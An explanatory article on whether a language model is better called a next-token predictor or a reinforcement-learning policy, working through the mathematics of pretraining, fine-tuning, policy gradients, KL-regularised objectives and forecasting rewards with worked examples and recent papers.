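# Is a language model a predictor or a policy? What the two words say about the network, its training and its use

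## What do "predictor" and "policy" mean, and why does the mathematics not separate them?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each unit of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the coding agents that run on the same models, write by repeating this step. Researchers call such a system a "predictor" or a "policy". "Predictor" comes from statistics and suits the first stage of training, in which the network learns to match existing text. "Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system to increase the score its own behaviour receives. In that field, a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

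In public, people usually argue about whether a language model is "just" a predictor. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models produce writing by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Kelsey Piper (2026), in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, called this kind of claim misinformation. Piper objected that predicting internet text is only one stage of training, after which companies train their models to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. A reader commented that "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors", and that the later training merely shifts the predictions. Scott Alexander (2026) argued in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that next-token prediction shaped the network, but that we can't infer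 from this what the network's inner workings look like.

Some writers on AI safety go further than Piper. They describe the most capable current models as reinforcement-learning models that started out as text predictors. They conclude that these models could go beyond imitating the best human programmers, as the Go program AlphaGo went beyond imitating human players.

Nobody in this dispute disagrees about what comes out of the network.

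### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

The units of text are tokens: words, or parts of words. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, works with a vocabulary of 32,000 of them. Whatever text goes in, the last layer of the network produces 32,000 numbers, and a standard function called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to one. After "The quick brown fox", a well-trained network puts a high probability on "jumps". (A real vocabulary might split "jumps" into "jump" and "s". Patel ignores this for simplicity, and nothing in the argument depends on it.)

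In symbols, the network computes

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

the probability of the next token given the tokens so far. This is a conditional distribution: it has a separate list of probabilities for every possible beginning. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. A network that knew nothing and spread its probability evenly over Patel's vocabulary would give the nine-word sentence about the fox and the dog a probability of about $2.84 \times 10^{-41}$. Training on that sentence raises the number.

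The network only produces the list of probabilities. Separate software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in, until the response is complete. In the simplest case the software samples, drawing a token at random with the probabilities the network assigned. In *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, McGoldrick (2026) writes this procedure as a two-line loop and grants that it has the "shape" of a next-token predictor, but objects that a reader can learn very little from the shape about what training has put into the network.

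### Three stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the software runs the network over an enormous body of existing text and, at each position, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next. It then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that this token would have received a higher probability. The result is a base model, whose continuations can look odd to someone expecting an answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. This is a reasonable guess at how a scraped web page might continue.

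Supervised fine-tuning uses the same operation on different text. Developers collect questions with good answers, insert special tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and train the network to predict the next token of the answers. Patel says this stage is "no different from pre-training" except that it uses far less data, chosen more carefully. According to Lambert, the early recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million.

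In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training text. It produces responses to a prompt, each response receives a score, called the reward, and the training software makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely and those of low-scoring responses less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check, such as running a program against its tests. McGoldrick places this loop beside the pretraining loop, and the two are nearly the same, since both make a token more likely after the text that preceded it. The difference is that pretraining does this to tokens that occurred in somebody's text, while reinforcement learning does it to tokens from responses that scored well.

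Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together make up post-training, and companies interleave them in various orders. Lambert gave the same unfinished sentence about 2006 to the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3, which has had both kinds of training. It replied with two short sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Its behaviour is very different after post-training, but the network still takes in text and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

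### The two formulas

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a function $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. A textbook example is a cart with a pole balanced on it. The situation is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The possible actions are pushing the cart left or right, and a policy gives the probability of each push in every possible situation.

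To get a language model out of this definition, let the situation be the text so far and let the action be the next token. Then

$$\pi(a \mid s) = p(x_{t+1} = a \mid x_1, \dots, x_t), \qquad s = (x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

The predictor and the policy are the same function, with the same inputs and the same output probabilities. Calling the network a policy instead of a predictor requires no change to it, and the term applies to a base model as much as to a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this substitution at the start of their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) makes it in one sentence: "The language model can be viewed as a policy". Patel writes $\pi(a \mid s)$ in the formula for ordinary next-token training, several pages before any reinforcement learning appears.

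The match extends to whole sequences. For any system that acts step by step, the probability of a particular history is

$$\rho_0(s_1) \times \pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \times \pi(a_2 \mid s_2) \times P(s_3 \mid s_2, a_2) \times \cdots$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the probability of the starting situation, and $P$ describes how the surroundings respond to each action. For the cart, $P$ contains the physics. For a model writing a response there is almost nothing to put there. As *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (2025) sets the problem up, the next situation is simply the old text with the new token attached. That happens with certainty, so every $P$ equals one and drops out. What remains is the probability of the prompt times the product of the next-token probabilities, which is the formula for the probability of a text that a statistician would have written down without having heard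 of policies. (If a user's reply or a search result arrives halfway through, $P$ comes back in, because the model does not determine that text.)

Even how much text counts as one action is the analyst's choice. In describing RLHF, Lambert treats the entire response as one action. The model answers a prompt, the answer gets a single score, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of the answer. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* treats every token as an action. Both descriptions fit the same network because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

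The shared notation has limited significance. Zhao and colleagues say they want a common notation for comparing training methods, not a reduction of language modelling to classical reinforcement learning. The substitution is also easy to make. A table of tomorrow's weather given today's sky has the form $\pi(a \mid s)$ too, with "rain" as one of the actions, but it would make little sense to call the table a policy, because drawing "rain" from it does not cause rain. A language model is unusual because a system can both forecast a token and produce it.

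### One table, read twice

An invented example can show where the predictor and policy readings differ. Suppose a base model has learned from an archive of old trail descriptions. Of the descriptions that contain "At the fork, turn", 60% continue with "left", 30% with "right" and 10% with "back". The model has learned the archive well, so it gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

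Read as a forecast, the table is complete as it stands. Read as a rule for choosing, it still lacks a step, because somebody has to decide how a word gets picked. Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, makes this distinction carefully. The trained network is the policy network. The policy is the network together with a sampling rule, since only the two together fix the chance of each output. (Turner recommends "policy" as the neutral term because "agent" presupposes goals and plans that nobody has yet shown to be there.) Three common rules, applied to the same network, give three further policies:

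| Next word | Sample directly | Always take the likeliest word | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| right | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| back | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Temperature 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which favours words that were already likely. Top-p 0.9 keeps the most likely words until they cover 90% of the probability, discards the rest and rescales. Software settings like these change what a chatbot does without changing the network's parameters.

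Suppose a landslide has carried away the left-hand path since the descriptions were written. Only the right-hand path now reaches the mountain hut, and turning back leads to the car park.

The original table is correct as a forecast of the archive, because it describes what people wrote, and they wrote "left" 60 times in a hundred. The landslide is irrelevant to that. The table would be wrong if another batch of descriptions from the same archive used "left" only 30 times in a hundred.

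The table does badly in a phone app that tells walkers where to go. Sampling directly from it sends 30 walkers in a hundred to the hut, sampling at temperature 0.5 sends about 20, and top-p sampling sends about 33. Always taking the most likely word sends everyone to the landslide. The best rule for the app gives "right" a probability of one. As a forecast of the archive, that rule is about as bad as a table can be, because it gives probability zero to words that occur 70 times in a hundred, which makes its log loss, the penalty used in pretraining, infinite.

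So a table can be a perfect predictor of the archive but useless as a policy for directing walkers, and improving it for the walkers makes it a worse predictor of the archive. The app's own output can't show whether the table is a good forecast, because a forecast has to be checked against text from another source. If the app samples directly from the table, it will write "left" for about 60 walkers in a hundred, matching the table's probability, but its output would match any other table it sampled from equally well.

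McGoldrick gives an example from chess. One system learns from a database of grandmaster games and predicts the move a grandmaster would play. Another, an idealised engine, has explored every possible game and picks the move with the best chance of winning. Both take a position and return a move. But if grandmasters usually misplay a position, the first system should give their bad move a high probability, even though the engine should not play it.

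Philosophers drew this distinction long before language models existed. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe defines "prediction" broadly enough to include orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future, and distinguishes them by how people justify them. A speaker justifies "it will rain" with evidence, and "I will turn right at the fork" with a reason for turning right.

Section 32 of the book gives the famous case of a man who goes round town buying what is on his shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. The difference between them shows only when there is a mistake, such as butter on the list and margarine in the basket. Michael Thompson writes in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) that the detective corrects his list, while the shopper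 corrects the contents of the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

The comparison with language models needs some care, because training changes the network in both cases. In pretraining, the network's probabilities correspond to the detective's list and the text to what is already in the basket, so any mismatch is an error in the list. In reinforcement learning, the reward corresponds to the shopping list and the tokens to what ends up in the basket, and training changes the shopper. A table of probabilities, like a list on paper, doesn't show which kind of list it is.

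### Four things the words can be about

Anyone who says a model is a predictor rather than a policy must therefore be talking about something other than the form of its output, and there are four possibilities.

Calling a language model a predictor or a policy may be a claim about its training objective. A base model is trained to match its probabilities to existing text, and reinforcement learning adds a score for the model's own responses. The claim may instead be about the internal computation: whether the network arrives at its probabilities by working out what some writer would put next, by comparing where different continuations would lead, or by some process that neither phrase describes well. It may also be about use. A person can read the probabilities, for instance to find the most surprising word in a document, or can use the sampled tokens as advice, code or commands. Finally,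 the claim may be about feedback, meaning whether the model's output changes its later inputs, within the same conversation or in its next round of training.

Much of the disagreement over "just next-token predictors" comes from confusing a model's training objective, the form of its output, its internal computation and its use. Harper's sentence is about the internal computation, since it is meant to explain how the writing is produced. Piper answers it largely with facts about the objective. The reader who insisted that models are predictors at every stage was right about the form of the output, but every policy's output has that form too. The sentence "a base model is a predictor" is true of the objective, but it is false of the use once somebody samples directions from the model and follows them up the path.

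## What do prediction training and reinforcement learning each ask of a network?

A training objective is a rule for scoring a network's output. Pretraining and reinforcement learning score different things, as an example with two possible tokens shows. Suppose that in an archive of trail descriptions, the words "At the fork, turn" are followed by "left" 70% of the time and "right" 30% of the time.

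### Scoring a probability

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that occurred, measured in nats. If the network gives "left" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.105 nats when "left" comes next and 2.303 when "right" does. The average penalty over the whole archive is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303, or 0.765 nats. If the network gives "left" a probability of 0.7 instead, the average is 0.611 nats.

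No other report does better. If the network reports a probability $q$ for "left", its average penalty is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q).$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.7$, and the penalty rises on both sides. The same holds for a vocabulary of any size. Write $p$ for the true probabilities and $q$ for the reported ones. Then

$$-\sum_x p(x) \ln q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

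The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains even for a reader who knows the true probabilities. It is 0.611 here, and no network can reduce it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the reported probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and for a report of 0.9 it is 0.154.

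A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities is the only way to get the best average score. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the Brier score as the most common rule for judging forecasters. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Someone who knows nothing and forecasts 50% for everything scores 0.25. On the trail archive, a report of 0.9 is so overconfident that it also averages 0.25.

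### Scoring a guess

Now let the software draw one token from the network and give it a reward of 1 if it matches the archive's next word and 0 if it doesn't. If the network writes "left" with probability $\pi$, the average reward is

$$0.7\pi + 0.3(1-\pi) = 0.3 + 0.4\pi.$$

This is linear in $\pi$, so its maximum is at an endpoint. A network that always writes "left" earns an average reward of 0.70, while one that samples at the true frequencies earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

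| Probability of "left" | Average log loss | Average Brier score | Average reward for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Every column uses the same archive. Under log loss or the Brier score, the network does best by reporting how often each word occurs. Under the match reward, it does best by picking the more common word every time, so the 70% figure matters only because it is larger than 30%.

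The line is straight for any reward that depends only on the response, because the average reward is a sum of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities. Moving probability from a lower-reward response to one with the highest reward therefore always raises the average. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that, in practice, this leads to policies that put much of their probability on single outputs. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the average doesn't depend on how the policy divides probability among them. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that always gives the same correct answer then earns as much as one that spreads its probability over every correct answer.

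### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning usually has to improve the average reward without knowing what reward untried responses would have received. The standard method, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and can be derived in two lines of calculus.

Write $\pi_\theta(a)$ for the probability of response $a$ when the network has parameters $\theta$, and $r(a)$ for its reward. The average reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)$. Its gradient, written $\nabla$, lists how fast $J$ changes as each parameter changes:

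$$\nabla J = \sum_a r(a)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(a).$$

This sum runs over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \ln \pi$, and substituting that turns the sum into an average over the policy's own samples:

$$\nabla J = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(a)\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a)\,\big].$$

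In the policy gradient method, the software samples a response, looks up its reward, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes that response more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward. In practice, it first subtracts the average reward, so that responses with below-average rewards become less likely. Subtracting a constant leaves the gradient unchanged on average because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one.

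For a network that ends in a softmax, the gradient of the average reward $J$ with respect to the raw score of response $a$ is $\pi(a)\,(r(a) - J)$. In the earlier walking app, the base model gave "left", "right" and "back" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the developer cares only about keeping walkers away from the landslide on the left, so the rewards are 0, 1 and 1. The average reward is then 0.4, and the gradients are −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. "Right" and "back" earn the same reward, but the gradient for "right" is three times as large because the base model made it three times as likely.

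In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) trace the loss of variety in trained models to this multiplication by the current probability. More likely outcomes get larger updates, which make them more likely still. They correct this by dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes training settle at probabilities proportional to the rewards.

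### One gradient, written two ways

Pretraining already contains the same division. Suppose the next token in the text is $y^*$. Reducing the log loss means moving the parameters along $\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y^*)$. Nothing here involves sampling, since the text supplies $y^*$, but the expression can be rewritten as if it did:

$$\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y^*) \;=\; \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(a)}\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[ \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y^*)}\, \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(a) \right].$$

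The symbol $\mathbf{1}[a = y^*]$ is 1 when the sampled token matches the correct one and 0 when it doesn't. The last expression is a policy gradient in which the reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y^*)$ for a match and 0 for any other token. If the network gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, sampling produces it about once in a hundred tries, and the reward of 100 compensates for that rarity. Wrong tokens lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one.

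In the trail example, log loss differs from the match reward by the factor $1/\pi$. Suppose the network gives "left" a probability of 0.9. With the plain match reward, "left" earns 0.7 on average and "right" earns 0.3, so training raises the probability of "left" further. With the factor included, "left" earns 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and "right" earns 0.3/0.1, or 3, so training lowers the probability of "left". The two averages are equal only when the network gives "left" exactly 0.7, and at that point training stops changing the probabilities.

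The identity holds only if the software treats $1/\pi$ as a fixed number at each step and recomputes it at the next. As an ordinary reward for the policy to maximise, $1/\pi$ would be useless, because the network produces $y^*$ with probability $\pi(y^*)$ and receives a reward of $1/\pi(y^*)$ when it does, so the average reward is 1 whatever the parameters are. The two kinds of training therefore share the form of each update, but this doesn't imply that pretraining maximises some fixed reward.

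Several papers from 2025 used the identity to reinterpret supervised fine-tuning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives it for whole responses, and *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives it for single tokens in pretraining. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) and *GFT* (2026) contain the same formula. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead derives the gradient by treating the demonstrations as samples from a fixed dataset, each with weight 1. The two versions are consistent because a token from the dataset with weight 1 and a token from the model with weight $1/\pi$ produce the same average update.

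They do differ on whether the factor is a fault. Wu, Zhou and colleagues blame it for fine-tuned models' tendency to memorise their examples. The implied reward is huge when the model gives a demonstration a low probability, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* adds that its variance has no upper bound. That is true of the sampled version, but ordinary fine-tuning never samples. Its push on the raw score of the correct token is $1 - \pi$, which can't exceed 1. Without the factor, the push would be $\pi(1-\pi)$. For a token with probability 0.01, the push is 0.99 with the factor and 0.0099 without it, a hundredfold difference.

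Wu, Zhou and colleagues cancelled the factor by multiplying each token's loss by its current probability, a method they call Dynamic Fine-Tuning. They trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised the average over five benchmarks by 15.66 points, compared with 2.09 points for ordinary fine-tuning. On mathematical olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 15.88% to 12.63%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.08%.

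Those are large gains on problems where the model can settle on any one correct solution. But cancelling the factor also turns the objective back into the straight line. On the trail archive, Dynamic Fine-Tuning would push the probability of "left" past 0.7 towards 1, which would spoil a model whose probabilities are meant to match how often each word occurs.

The factor can be adjusted as well as removed. Wu, Wang and colleagues made it one setting in a family of pretraining rewards and trained models of up to 20 billion parameters with different settings. The models that concentrated more probability on the correct token did better after reinforcement learning, contrary to the common expectation that a model with more varied outputs has more to explore.

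The same factor appears at the level of whole problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, reinforcement learning with a 0/1 reward raises the average of $p$, while maximum likelihood, the principle behind log loss, raises the average of $\ln p$. The second gradient is the first divided by $p$. An extra percentage point of success on a problem the model solves 1% of the time counts fifty times as much, under likelihood, as the same point on a problem it solves half the time. Under the plain reward the two count equally. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the logarithm as

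$$\ln p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

and shows that ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. To recover more terms, the software divides the summed update by the number of successful samples instead of the number of samples. The resulting models needed up to 20 times less sampling than models trained with a standard method to reach the same coverage of correct answers.

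### Staying close to the base model

Many recipes for reinforcement learning on language models include something that pure reward maximisation lacks, a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. With $b$ for the base model's distribution and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the objective is

$$J_\beta(q) = \sum_y q(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{b(y)}.$$

The best distribution has a simple formula, and the proof takes one rearrangement. Put both terms inside a single logarithm:

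$$J_\beta(q) = \beta \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{b(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{q(y)}.$$

The numerator doesn't add up to one, so let $Z = \sum_y b(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and define $q^*(y) = b(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$. Then

$$J_\beta(q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{q^*(y)}.$$

The last sum is a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when $q = q^*$. The best policy is therefore the base model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities add up to one. This formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts.

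For the walking app, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1, it gives:

| | left | right | back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Best policy, β = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At β = 1 each point of reward multiplies a word's odds by about 2.7, and at β = 0.25 by about 55. "Right" stays three times as likely as "back" in every row, because both earn the same reward and "right" was three times as likely in the base model. The last row is the base model with the landslide answers deleted. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to the base model of all distributions that never send anyone left. If β were exactly zero, the filtered model would not be the only optimum, because always answering "back" would earn just as much.

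Dymetman credits the theorem in this form to Tomasz Korbak and colleagues. In 2022 Korbak and two co-authors argued that the procedure is better described as Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis accounts for the evidence, then rescales. In the formula for $q^*$, the base model is the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ measures the fit to the evidence. The evidence here is that the response is good, and β sets how much weight that evidence gets.

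On this reading, the KL penalty not only keeps training stable but also makes the target a revised forecast instead of a single best answer. Deciding which distribution is wanted and finding a network that produces it are also separate steps. Reinforcement learning is one way to do the second. Another is to sample from the base model and throw away the bad responses, which gives the last row of the table exactly.

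Critics of the argument said the penalty mainly keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing too fast when the reward is imperfect. If one response is truly best, they argued, the model should give it every time, and a developer who wants variety should build it into the reward. Supporters replied that rewards for language are never perfect and that human text already contains much of what people value, so there is good reason to keep the model close to that text. Both sides accept the formula but disagree about what the model is for.

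The formula describes trained networks only in part, for two reasons. First, networks usually can't represent the target exactly. Dymetman gives an example with five possible responses, three of them valid. One candidate policy gives a valid response 93% of the time and is almost identical to the filtered model. Another gives a valid response 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. The second policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.06, so lowering the penalty to approach the filtered model can push a real network towards a few stock answers. Second, some recent recipes drop the penalty altogether, which leaves no Bayesian target to approach.

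The second result bears on whether the detour through a reward is needed at all. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares RLHF with methods that fit the policy directly to people's choices between pairs of answers. If the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences, and training is perfect, both end at the same optimum, the policy that makes those recorded choices most likely. In experiments on summarising forum posts, though, reinforcement-style training on fresh samples still won. A 1.4-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries 56.1% of the time with fresh samples and 49.7% without, according to a GPT-4o judge. The paper's favoured explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model is easier to learn from limited data than a policy is. (The likelihood here is that of people's judgements. It isn't the likelihood of the next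 token in a document.)

### When something else writes part of the text

People thinking about agents raised a different objection to the Bayesian reading. In the calculation above, the model writes the whole response. If it queries a search engine or talks with a person, part of the transcript comes from elsewhere, and the best policy is no longer the one that reproduces a desired distribution of transcripts.

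Suppose an app recommends either a footbridge or a ferry to a walker heading for a hut. The footbridge always gets the walker there, but late, so recommending it earns a reward of 0.6. The ferry runs on half of all days, and recommending it earns 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. The base model recommends each route half the time, and β is 0.25.

The app's developer can only change the recommendation, so the best policy under the KL penalty uses the average reward of each option, 0.6 for the footbridge and 0.5 for the ferry, and recommends the ferry 40% of the time. If the developer instead applies the Bayesian formula to complete transcripts, which include whether the ferry ran, the transcripts in which it ran get a weight of $e^4$ and the ferry's share of recommendations rises to 72%. The same calculation raises the probability that the ferry runs from 50% to 98%. That is a reasonable inference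 about trips that went well, but the app's recommendation can't change how often the ferry runs.

Korbak accepted that interaction makes the difference between a policy and a model of text clearer. One can still treat the policy as a separate distribution for each situation, but the best distribution in each may well put all its probability on a single action, which is arguably what the developer of an agent wants.

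### Reinforcement learning for prediction

So far the match reward has stood for reinforcement learning and log loss for prediction. Since 2025 researchers have mixed them in both directions.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model to predict the next token of ordinary text. The model writes out some reasoning and then guesses the token, and the reward is 1 if the guess matches the text. On the easiest of three sets of tokens from competition mathematics, the starting model was right 41.60% of the time with ordinary prediction and 3.31% of the time when it reasoned first. After training, it was right 45.11% of the time when it reasoned first. On the hardest set, the starting model scored 20.43% with ordinary prediction, and the trained model scored 23.75% when it reasoned first. Training therefore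 improved accuracy, which is what the reward measures, but the reward does not favour a model that also estimates accurately how often its guess will be wrong.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, chose a reward that does. Their model writes a short thought before the next token, then assigns probabilities to that token in the usual way. The reward for the thought is

$$r = \ln p(x_t \mid \text{text so far, thought}) - \ln \bar{p}(x_t \mid \text{text so far}),$$

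where $\bar{p}$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the network that gets no thought. Averaged over real text, this equals the reduction in log loss that the thought brings about. A single set of parameters does both jobs. It is a policy for the thoughts, which training reinforces according to their results, and a predictor of the text, with log loss as the measure of those results. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 36.03 across a suite of mathematics and science tests, against 30.85 after further ordinary pretraining on the same tokens.

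For questions with known answers, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) rewards a line of reasoning by the log probability the model then assigns to the reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict whole segments of text.

When a model is trained by reinforcement learning to forecast real events, the probability is part of the text it writes, so choosing the number is an action. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model reads a question about a future event, reasons, and writes a number such as 0.7. The reward is minus the Brier score once the outcome is known. If the event has a 70% chance given what the model knows, the policy with the highest average reward writes "0.7" every time. Its distribution over tokens has collapsed onto one string, as expected under reward maximisation,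 and the forecast in that string is correct.

The choice of proper scoring rule affects training results in practice, even though all proper rules have the same optimum. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions from the news, using five different proper rules as the reward. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.110 before training. After 200 training steps, it had fallen to 0.043 with the logarithmic rule, but only to 0.095 with a rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences between rules mean little, but the difference between these two is large. Turtel and colleagues left out the KL penalty, which keeps a model near a reference model, because a forecaster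 trained with it no longer does best by reporting its own probability estimate.

A seemingly technical step in the training software can also change the forecast a model is trained toward. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *AlphaBet* that the subtraction is harmless for forecasting but the division distorts it, because dividing reduces the weight of each outcome in proportion to how much the scores vary when that outcome occurs. If an event has a true probability of 70% and the model's forecasts cluster tightly around 0.7, small changes in the forecast affect the Brier score more than twice as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The division therefore reduces the weight of non-occurrences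 more. The effective target becomes about 0.84, and it rises further as the forecasts move toward it.

Ye and colleagues' system also has to find its own evidence. A single policy searches a dated news archive, reads articles and reports probabilities at several dates before each event. Its shortfall from the ideal forecast splits exactly into two parts. The information gap is the error from not finding the relevant articles, and the reporting gap is the error from misjudging the articles it found. Training lowered the Brier score on one benchmark from 0.731 to 0.626 (the score can run up to 2 for questions with several possible outcomes), and tests that swapped the evidence between models showed that both gaps shrank. Choosing what to search for is choosing an action by any definition, and the system does it only to improve its predictions.

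It takes surprisingly little to turn a reward for guesses into a reward for honest probabilities. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes one way: sample an answer, and give it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model had assigned to it. If $c_a$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, the average update is

$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a - p_a)\, \nabla \ln p_a = \sum_a (c_a - p_a)\, \nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2} \nabla \sum_a (c_a - p_a)^2,$$

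which is half the update that would reduce the Brier score directly. On the trail archive, a network that gives "left" 0.9 would earn 0.7 − 0.9 for it on average and 0.3 − 0.1 for "right", and training would move it back towards 0.7. Without the subtraction, the paper expects an overconfident model.

### Training one network to act and to predict

Training agents offers a second way to mix prediction with reinforcement learning. After each action, an agent receives a response from its environment, such as a program's error message or the contents of a web page. Standard reinforcement learning uses the reward at the end and leaves these responses out of the loss. But each response is text that follows known earlier text, like a sentence in pretraining data, so the network can also be trained to predict it.

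Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, put the replies to use. They add two losses, both acting on the same parameters:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}.$$

The first loss applies to the tokens of the agent's own actions and depends on the reward. The second loss applies to the tokens of the replies and depends on how well the network predicts them. This makes the network a world model, a predictor of what its surroundings do. The weight $\lambda$ is large while the agent is failing and shrinks as it succeeds. In ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO completed 70.0% of tasks without the second loss and 77.9% with it. With a 7-billion-parameter model the gain was smaller, from 77.6% to 80.6%.

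For the prediction half of this training, Lu and colleagues replaced log loss, $-\ln p$, with $1 - p$, because they found that log loss put too much weight on unpredictable details such as product codes. They also ignored tokens that the network already predicted confidently. Averaged over possible replies, $1 - p$ is again linear in the network's probabilities, so the network does best by raising the probability of the most likely reply until it reaches the confidence threshold. That suits an agent that needs to know roughly what happens next, but the resulting probabilities needn't match how often each reply occurs.

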